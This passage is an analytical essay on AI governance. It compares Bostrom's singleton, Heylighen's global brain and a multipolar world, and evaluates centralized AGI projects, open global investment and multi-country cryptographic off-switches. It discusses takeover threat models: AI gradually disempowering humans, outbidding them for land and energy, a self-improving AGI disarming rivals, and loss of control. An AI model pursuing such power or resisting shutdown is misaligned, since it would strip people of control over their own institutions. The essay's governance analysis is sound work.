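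Bostrom expects cryptography to make some singletons harder to form. It could also help people plot against an established one by hiding their messages. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a ruler who tried a trillion of them every second would need more than ten billion billion years to try them all.

A ruler could still defend itself against plotters who use encryption. A camera can record a message before the sender encrypts it, and a reliable lie detector could reveal a plot when a suspect is questioned. A singleton that controlled the factories could build surveillance into every device. It could also use cryptography to make weapons that obey only orders signed with its secret key. Nobody, including its generals, could then turn the weapons against it without stealing the key.

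None of this guarantees permanence. Even a 0.1 percent risk of collapse each year gives a regime only a 50 percent chance of surviving for about 700 years. For a regime to last indefinitely, that risk would have to keep falling quickly, as with the loyalty of distant colonies, and no government has ever come close to achieving this.

### When a singleton goes bad

A singleton that is hard to overthrow is good only if it governs well, because there would be no outside societies to limit the damage if it governed badly. Bostrom notes that when one state among many fails, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may gradually reach those who stay. More successful societies can also inspire reform or revolution there.

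If each state had a 10 percent chance per century of turning bad, and each bad state had a 50 percent chance per century of recovering with outside help, about one state in six would be bad at any time in the long run. A singleton with the same risk and no chance of recovery would have a 65 percent chance of being bad after ten centuries, and that chance would keep rising.

A world of separate states has permanent risks of its own, though. If it has a 10 percent chance per century of a war that nobody survives, it has a 65 percent chance of ruin within ten centuries. The comparison therefore depends on whether a singleton is less likely to turn bad than separate states are to destroy one another. Bostrom doesn't estimate either risk.

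### When a global brain goes bad

A global brain could go wrong without a bad ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might replace people in one role after another until humanity permanently lost its influence, even though nobody had seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on them. About 60 percent of American national output pays for labour, and workers use their wages to buy what they want. States depend on taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. Harmful ideologies have limits too, since a belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI does the work, produces the tax revenue and spreads the ideas, all these constraints weaken. Kulveit and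 colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

This is a particular problem for Heylighen's model of the market, because demand sets the market's goal. Suppose people account for 95 percent of all spending, and AI systems that buy things for their own operations account for 5 percent. If human spending grows by 2 percent a year and AI spending by 10 percent, the two are equal after 39 years. People then spend more than twice as much as they did at the start, but they account for only half of the demand. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

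Governments could tax AI and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. An AI-run police force might also stop protests before they spread. As with Schneider's megasystems, nobody would have authority over the whole system.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will receive the income from the systems' work. A few people would become extremely powerful while the rest lost influence. Davidson guesses that if AI is reliably under human direction, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He expects the leaders of the main countries and AI companies to be few enough to negotiate,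 with truthful AI advisers to warn them.

This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would benefit, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group at the top. It also suggests that a failing global brain could drift towards a singleton if the few who kept power joined forces or one defeated the others.

But owning something on paper does not always mean controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. The owners of AI companies could likewise end up approving decisions they no longer understand. The comparison is imperfect, because earlier kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

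Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help, whereas a coup may not. Whether people can use that time depends on what they can still do once they see the problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding lost human skills would cost so much that institutions would have no good reason to try. For example, a hospital that had left diagnosis to AI for forty years might have no doctor who could teach it. Nobody has yet worked out where this threshold lies for any real system.

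The same work warns that a right of appeal can hide people's loss of influence. If AI systems judge the appeals and almost none succeed, the procedure makes decisions look legitimate without giving people any say in them. Institutions may then feel free to hand even more decisions to AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the decline worse. In his view, people would notice the decline, argue about it and organize against it, so events could change direction or reverse. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

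He is probably right about the early stages, when striking workers can still stop production. Later, a strike would achieve little because employers would no longer need the strikers. People would therefore have to resist while they still had something to withhold, but a slow decline makes resistance easy to put off. Resistance might also succeed in some countries and fail in others. That could split a global brain into blocs, and the countries that had limited AI would then have to keep up with those that had not.

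### Whether people could stop using the network

Heylighen claims that people could end the global brain by no longer using it, but he also writes on Principia Cybernetica Web that the benefits of belonging would be very hard to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect parts of culture to become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Even a better network might not attract enough people. In the example of competing standards, an alternative that was twice as good needed more than a third of all users before it could grow. Someone would have to persuade those people to move together, and would probably have to use the existing network to do so.

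When Heylighen made this claim in 2000, people wrote the web's pages and clicked its links, so without them the web would have had almost nothing to process. AI agents can now write, search and trade with one another. If they also ran the power stations and factories, the network could keep running without any human users while still using the land and energy that people needed.

People would then have to shut the machines down, which is much harder than logging off. If the same machines ran the farms and the water supply, a shutdown could kill many of the people it was meant to free. People could prepare by keeping some farms, clinics and waterworks that worked without the network, but these would cost more to run, and anyone who paid for them would be at a disadvantage until they were needed. A singleton could order everyone to share that cost, while each country in a global brain would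 have a reason to leave it to the others.

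## What each account predicts and recommends for governing AI

Forecasts and recommendations are easy to confuse in this debate. Someone who expects a singleton may want to prevent it, and someone who hopes for a global brain may fear that a dictator will take control first. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is a forecast, and he accepts that the result could be bad. Heylighen welcomes the global brain but also thinks it will probably arrive whether or not anyone recommends it.

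AI governance in December 2026 looks most like a multipolar world. Rival companies are adopting shared protocols for their AI agents, much as Heylighen would expect. But a few American companies own most of the computing power, and nobody can enforce a rule on both the United States and China. The two sides' recommendations partly overlap. Global brain theorists mostly want control of AI to be widely distributed, and Bostrom has proposed spreading its ownership by letting people all over the world buy shares in the companies that build it.

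### Five tests

Neither Heylighen nor Bostrom made detailed predictions about AI companies, but their definitions imply some. Each account describes an end state that could be decades away, so the fairest test is whether the world is moving towards that state.

| Question | If a global brain is forming | If a singleton is forming | If the world stays multipolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many independent developers are at the frontier? | Many, and newcomers catch up | Fewer over time, or many that answer to one authority | Several, in at least two rival countries |
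| Who sets technical standards? | Open bodies, whose standards spread through use | The top-level agency, or whoever it allows | Each bloc, with some standards in common |
| Who can enforce rules? | Members, mostly by refusing to deal with offenders | One agency, against anyone | Each power, on its own territory |
| Can parties leave? | Yes, at a growing cost | No | The strongest can |
| Where is the computing power? | With many owners in many countries | Under one agency's control, wherever the machines are | In a few countries, each controlling its own |

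Heylighen claims that the network stays ahead of any stand-alone machine. If he is right, no AI developer can keep a large lead, because whatever it learns soon reaches everyone else. To recognize a singleton, it is more useful to know who can switch the machines off than how many companies there are or where their data centres are. A top-level agency could license fifty companies and still order them all to stop.

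Both accounts also imply more global rules, more common standards and greater disadvantages for those who stay outside. Heylighen even suggests a supranational body to regulate the network. A new AI treaty would therefore be poor evidence for one account over the other. If the treaty was 80 percent likely under either account, its signing should not change the odds between them. An inspector's power to shut down data centres in both Tennessee and Inner Mongolia would be much better evidence for a singleton, because a singleton needs that power and a global brain should work without it.

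### A few companies and two governments

In November 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries in AI. With three leaders there is no singleton, but three is rather few for a network in which newcomers keep catching up. All three companies are American, so one government could in principle order them all to stop.

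The growing concentration in ownership of computing power is the clearest evidence against the global brain's predictions. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But several of these companies rent out capacity, so more organizations use the machines than own them. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that less than half of AI computing power probably went to the leading laboratories, but that their share might become much larger within a few years.

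The gap between countries is wide too. By Epoch AI's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. Huawei's best chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's, so China's share of computing performance is probably lower. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

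A five-to-one advantage does not amount to supremacy, because China can train its own models on its own chips, and the United States could not forcibly stop it without risking a nuclear war. The United States also depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). TSMC could cut off its customers, but it could not control how they use the chips they already have. This supports Heylighen's view that mutual dependence makes it hard for one organization to dominate the rest, though that dependence would be less reassuring if an army took Taiwan.

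### Shared protocols, separate laws

Heylighen's predictions are most accurate about technical standards. A language model without tools can only suggest steps, such as opening a calendar or sending an email, which a person then has to carry out. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* recounts that Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with such outside systems. Another protocol, Agent2Agent, lets agents on different platforms exchange information and tasks. According to the foundation's *Projects*, the foundation hosts Agent2Agent alongside other open standards.

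Agent2Agent moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) cites neutral governance as one reason for the move. Four more tools followed in October (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* names the donors as OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba, and says they aim to keep agent software from fragmenting.

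Alibaba is Chinese, so the foundation spans the main political divide. It resembles the World Wide Web Consortium, Heylighen's model for a regulator of the network. But these protocols specify little more than TCP/IP does. A singleton could also leave such details to engineers, so open protocols are only weak evidence against one.

Laws are more revealing because someone has to enforce them. California already requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that operates in all three states may well adopt one procedure that satisfies the strictest. Rules can converge this way without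 a central legislature, as Heylighen expects. But the states still rely on courts and fines, and none of their laws binds a laboratory that does business only in China.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The ban would still be national, and to make it worldwide the United States would have to persuade China to pass a similar law or find a way to compel it.

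In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft does not cover technology that developers have already published openly, or access through websites. A user in Brussels could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad. The network would stay connected, while the Chinese government decided which restricted technologies could be exported.

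Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on top of these national rules. In November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
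- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Countries could agree to all this and keep their own courts, companies and data centres, so the compact would be compatible with any column of the table. It may also require things that nobody knows how to deliver. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

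Taken together, the evidence fits the multipolar column best, because the two largest powers make their own rules and either could leave an agreement it disliked. The protocols fit the global brain column. The growing concentration of computing power points towards the singleton, but only slightly as long as five companies share that power and two governments have authority over most of the industry.

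### Last's two processes

Heylighen divides globalization into two processes. Connections between people and nations multiply, and global institutions emerge to regulate them. Last (2017) argues in *Global Commons in the Global Brain* that Heylighen's followers have neglected the difference between the two. Connectivity more or less grows by itself, because companies and users gain from each new link, but institutions need people to argue, compromise and decide. This helps explain why the protocols have spread faster than the treaties. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, Last complains that the emergence of global institutions "appears to be totally non-existent".

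That is an exaggeration. In his own list of political options, in P2P Foundation's *Typology of Global Commons-Lacking or Commons-Centric Institutions*, he describes the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization as parts of an emerging global bureaucracy. His complaint is that they protect creditors and markets and answer to almost nobody else.

His main point has held up, though. Within two years of the Model Context Protocol's introduction, rival companies were putting their agent tools under a common foundation. Governments have been slower. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for a compact on human oversight and safety, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact*, issued in September 2026, opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth. Two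 months later, Burnham was asking for a safety compact again.

Last thinks that if global brain theorists don't say what global institutions should look like, people who expect a single superintelligent machine will do so instead. He sees two versions of that danger. The inventor Ray Kurzweil trusts the free market to produce machines that bring about a utopia, while Bostrom, in Last's reading, represents the state. Last bases this reading on Bostrom's 2015 talk at the United Nations, which he says dealt exclusively with existential risks and how to control the technology. He concludes that the talk points towards "hierarchically centralized elite groups", a global state that develops AI in secret and stops others from developing it openly.

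This is a fair warning about where worrying only about catastrophe can lead, but it is weak evidence about what Bostrom wants. A person can believe that a technology needs strict control without wanting a secret world government to impose it.

### A global commons

Last considers four kinds of global order: a continuation of the existing institutions, a democratic world state that regulates markets and redistributes wealth, reliance on local communities alone, and a commons. He prefers the commons, in which people share resources and manage them democratically, outside both the market and the state.

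The global commons would have two parts, which Last describes in P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons*. In the automated commons, robots and AI would run basic services such as farming, energy, transport and health care. Nobody would own these systems privately, and everyone could use them. In the collaborative commons, people would exchange skills and knowledge through offer networks, relying on reputation instead of money. Last calls the method "guided self-organization", a phrase he borrows from Heylighen. People would set up institutions that steer the global brain in promising directions but leave it room to find its own solutions.

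Last acknowledges that some resources will stay scarce, that somebody has to maintain the systems, and that powerful interests will oppose the idea. He recommends Elinor Ostrom's work as a starting point for the first two problems. Her findings would help a town manage an automated farm, but would help less if the farm and a hospital in another country both needed the last 10 megawatts on a hot afternoon, because even with universal access, the same electricity can't go to both.

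Opposition from powerful interests is the harder problem. Last wants to turn multinational corporations into commons institutions, and five such corporations own most of the world's AI computing power. Their shareholders are unlikely to give it up voluntarily. A state could take it from them, but a state strong enough to do this everywhere would closely resemble the kind Last rejects. Governments have not yet taken up the question internationally. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, found that the G20's documents on AI leave ownership, profits and market power largely unexamined.

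Goertzel and colleagues offer more tools for a commons and are less hostile to markets. They think central planning could work better under an advanced AI "Nanny" than it did under politicians, but they see more promise in mutualism, a form of socialism in which people organize economic life through voluntary cooperation. Commons once suited only small, local communities, but the internet lets strangers on different continents share one.

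One proposal is an "open production network", which would show buyers how a product was made. A shopper could see that one shirt came from a safe factory and another from a dangerous one, and pay a little more for the first. This would help people act on values they already hold. But the dangerous factory could still sell to customers who don't check, and each shopper could still leave others to pay the extra.

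Goertzel and colleagues' offer networks also fit Heylighen's theory of challenges. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen treats an offer as an opportunity and a demand as a problem, so matching the two passes each challenge to someone who can deal with it. Competent AI agents could do much of the searching for matches. Whoever ran the matching software would need watching, because they could quietly put some people's offers ahead of others'.

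Veitas and Weinbaum are sceptical even of new institutions. They think society is changing too quickly for any stable structure to govern it, and that people should embrace the absence of a central body rather than fight it with world governments. Companies, states and online groups would form and dissolve as circumstances required. One of their reasons is that technology empowers individuals, such as Edward Snowden, who could defy the National Security Agency, the American electronic surveillance service, by leaking its secrets. They add that small groups can now disrupt the whole global system. That is a reason to doubt that a world government could keep order, but it is also the main reason to want one. If a few people with a powerful AI could start an epidemic, waiting for a suitable coalition to form might take too long.

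### The case for a single project

The strongest practical argument for centralizing AI development is that it gives developers more time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes companies that want to slow down, or claim to, but expect their competitors to overtake them if they do. They are in the same trap as rivals in an arms race. A joint project would let them move at a pace they all preferred.

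Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the second and four months ahead of the third, while the nearest foreign rival is a year behind. The leader can pause for two months before it loses the lead. If the three companies merge, they can pause for a year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that centralizing American development could extend the country's lead and give it time to pause. The foreign rival might respond by spending more and taking greater risks, which would shorten the possible pause.

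Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a different reason to care about who runs such a project. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then improves itself quickly into a superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm everyone else. It would then be a de facto world government, or in Bostrom's terms a singleton, even if nobody had meant to create one.

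Forethought presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast and how far AI advances, and on how few groups control it. If the possibility is serious, Forethought thinks several democratic governments should own the project, because they could check one another and company boards have no experience of governing a world. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed in advance rather than tied to its population, since a country might otherwise gain votes by copying digital citizens. A country of 10 million that doubled its population every year in this way would pass 1.4 billion in just over seven years.

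Forethought is less persuasive on why authoritarian countries should have no say. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. This ratio makes excluding the remaining billions look like a small loss, but they would live under the same world government, and the ratio is a poor guide to whether they would accept having no say in it.

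Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a concrete version, modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project. Other countries that did the same would get cheap access and a share of the profits, and those that did not would lose AI-related trade.

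Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, so it could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15 percent, giving all nine 67 percent, just over two-thirds. If one of the eight refused, the rest would probably need votes from outside the founding group.

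This arithmetic may be flawed, because companies could buy some of the remaining equity but only countries could vote. If companies bought the full 23 percent available to new members, and the votes attached to it were removed from the total, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5 percent. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the rule about the founders' consent would restrain it.

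*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* gives the fuller UN-centred version of the idea, with a broader membership. It describes a single AGI under an agency supported by the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, governments and companies. The AGI would be an "open agency" instead of one unified agent. Its processing could be widely distributed, but the institutions above it would still control it.

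### The case against

The main objection is that a project powerful enough to prevent a race could also do almost anything else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* concedes that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any one of its members. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* guesses that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power, but calls the question very unclear.

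Whether one AI project is safer than several depends on how likely each arrangement is to end in a loss of control or a seizure of power. In an invented example, four competing projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one will is 18.5 percent. A single project with time to be careful might cut the risk to 3 percent, but the people who run it might seize power. If competition would have prevented any seizure, the single project is safer only if its chance of leading to one is below about 16 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these numbers, so there is reason to doubt confident claims on either side.

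A single project could also be badly run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. For example, thieves would have only one target, and there would be no competitor to expose a mistake in the project's methods.

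Leaving AI to companies or to one country has problems too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that beyond a certain stage, a private company would make decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits, and a national project would raise a similar question of legitimacy. The paper names four institutions that could work together: domestic regulation, an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty like those for nuclear weapons, and a partnership between allied governments and companies. Inspectors and a treaty would limit dangerous projects without putting all development in one place.

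### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom's own proposal is further from a global state than most of these. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that ordinary corporations should develop AGI under government regulation, with shares available to people, funds and governments worldwide. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent each. In his introduction for LessWrong readers, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and adds that he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

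He has three reasons for it. Property law is old and tested, whereas a new international body would have to prove itself in a crisis. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the company from seizure, and would give rivals a reason to race a little less. The arrangement could also start at once, without a treaty.

Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world shares something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide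 is between 0.90 and 0.92.

Both figures describe extreme inequality, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence. A shareholder's portion of the profits can also differ from their portion of the votes. In his illustration, some shares carry 1 vote, some 10 and some 1,000. If a company issued 900 of the first kind, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, all with equal rights to profit, the holders of the last 10 would receive 1 percent of the profits and cast 85 percent of the votes. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests that the most powerful shares could go to the founders.

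Last's criticism doesn't fit this proposal. Bostrom prefers public companies to a secret state project, partly because he fears extreme concentrations of power. If anything, Bostrom has moved from the danger Last associated with the state towards the one Last associated with the market, since private investors would own the machines that Last wants to make common property.

Last might still be concerned, because Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there were one, the government could hinder its competitors, waive antitrust law and let it buy them. Bostrom also intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, and leaves what comes afterwards to people who will know more. A singleton with shareholders could still form then.

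Forethought and Bostrom disagree most over which institution would withstand pressure. Forethought expects a government to take over any company that gets close to AGI, and would rather have several governments plan for it now. Bostrom wants enough influential investors to make a takeover politically difficult, and some data centres abroad to make it less rewarding. His plan looks easier to start, but Forethought's would deal better with a company that becomes more powerful than the courts protecting its shareholders. Neither plan is likely to satisfy China, which Bostrom expects might continue its own projects even if it owned American shares.

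### Policies that both sides could accept

Someone who hopes for a global brain and someone who wants a singleton's protection could still both support the Manchester Compact's rules on reporting and independent checks. Reports give a network the feedback it needs to correct itself, and they help an authority notice danger early. Both could also support open protocols with common security rules, which let anyone join and make it easier to trace an agent that misbehaves. An expiry date on any new institution, like the interim arrangement Forethought proposes, would leave room to try something else if those in charge gave up power when the date came.

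Shared off-switches are a more ambitious possibility. In Bostrom's version, several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signals to the data centres, which stop operating if too few signals arrive. He proposes this to protect foreign investors, but a similar system could halt a dangerous AI.

The number of countries that must agree makes a great difference. Suppose nine countries have keys, and each decides independently whether to stop the machines. Each has an 80 percent chance of deciding to stop them in a real emergency and a 10 percent chance in a false alarm. The results are as follows.

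| Countries needed to stop the machines | Chance of stopping in an emergency | Chance of stopping in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 91% | 0.006% |
| 9 | 13% | Almost none |

Five or six works well here, and no single government, whether nervous or stubborn, can decide the matter. Real allies would do worse than the table suggests, because they share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes. But the arrangement gives each side something it wants, since no member controls the system alone and the members together can stop it.

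The switch works only on machines that have it installed. If a large country refuses to install it and keeps training more powerful models, Heylighen's approach would be to cut that country off from trade and technology and wait for it to cooperate, while a singleton could force it to comply without waiting.
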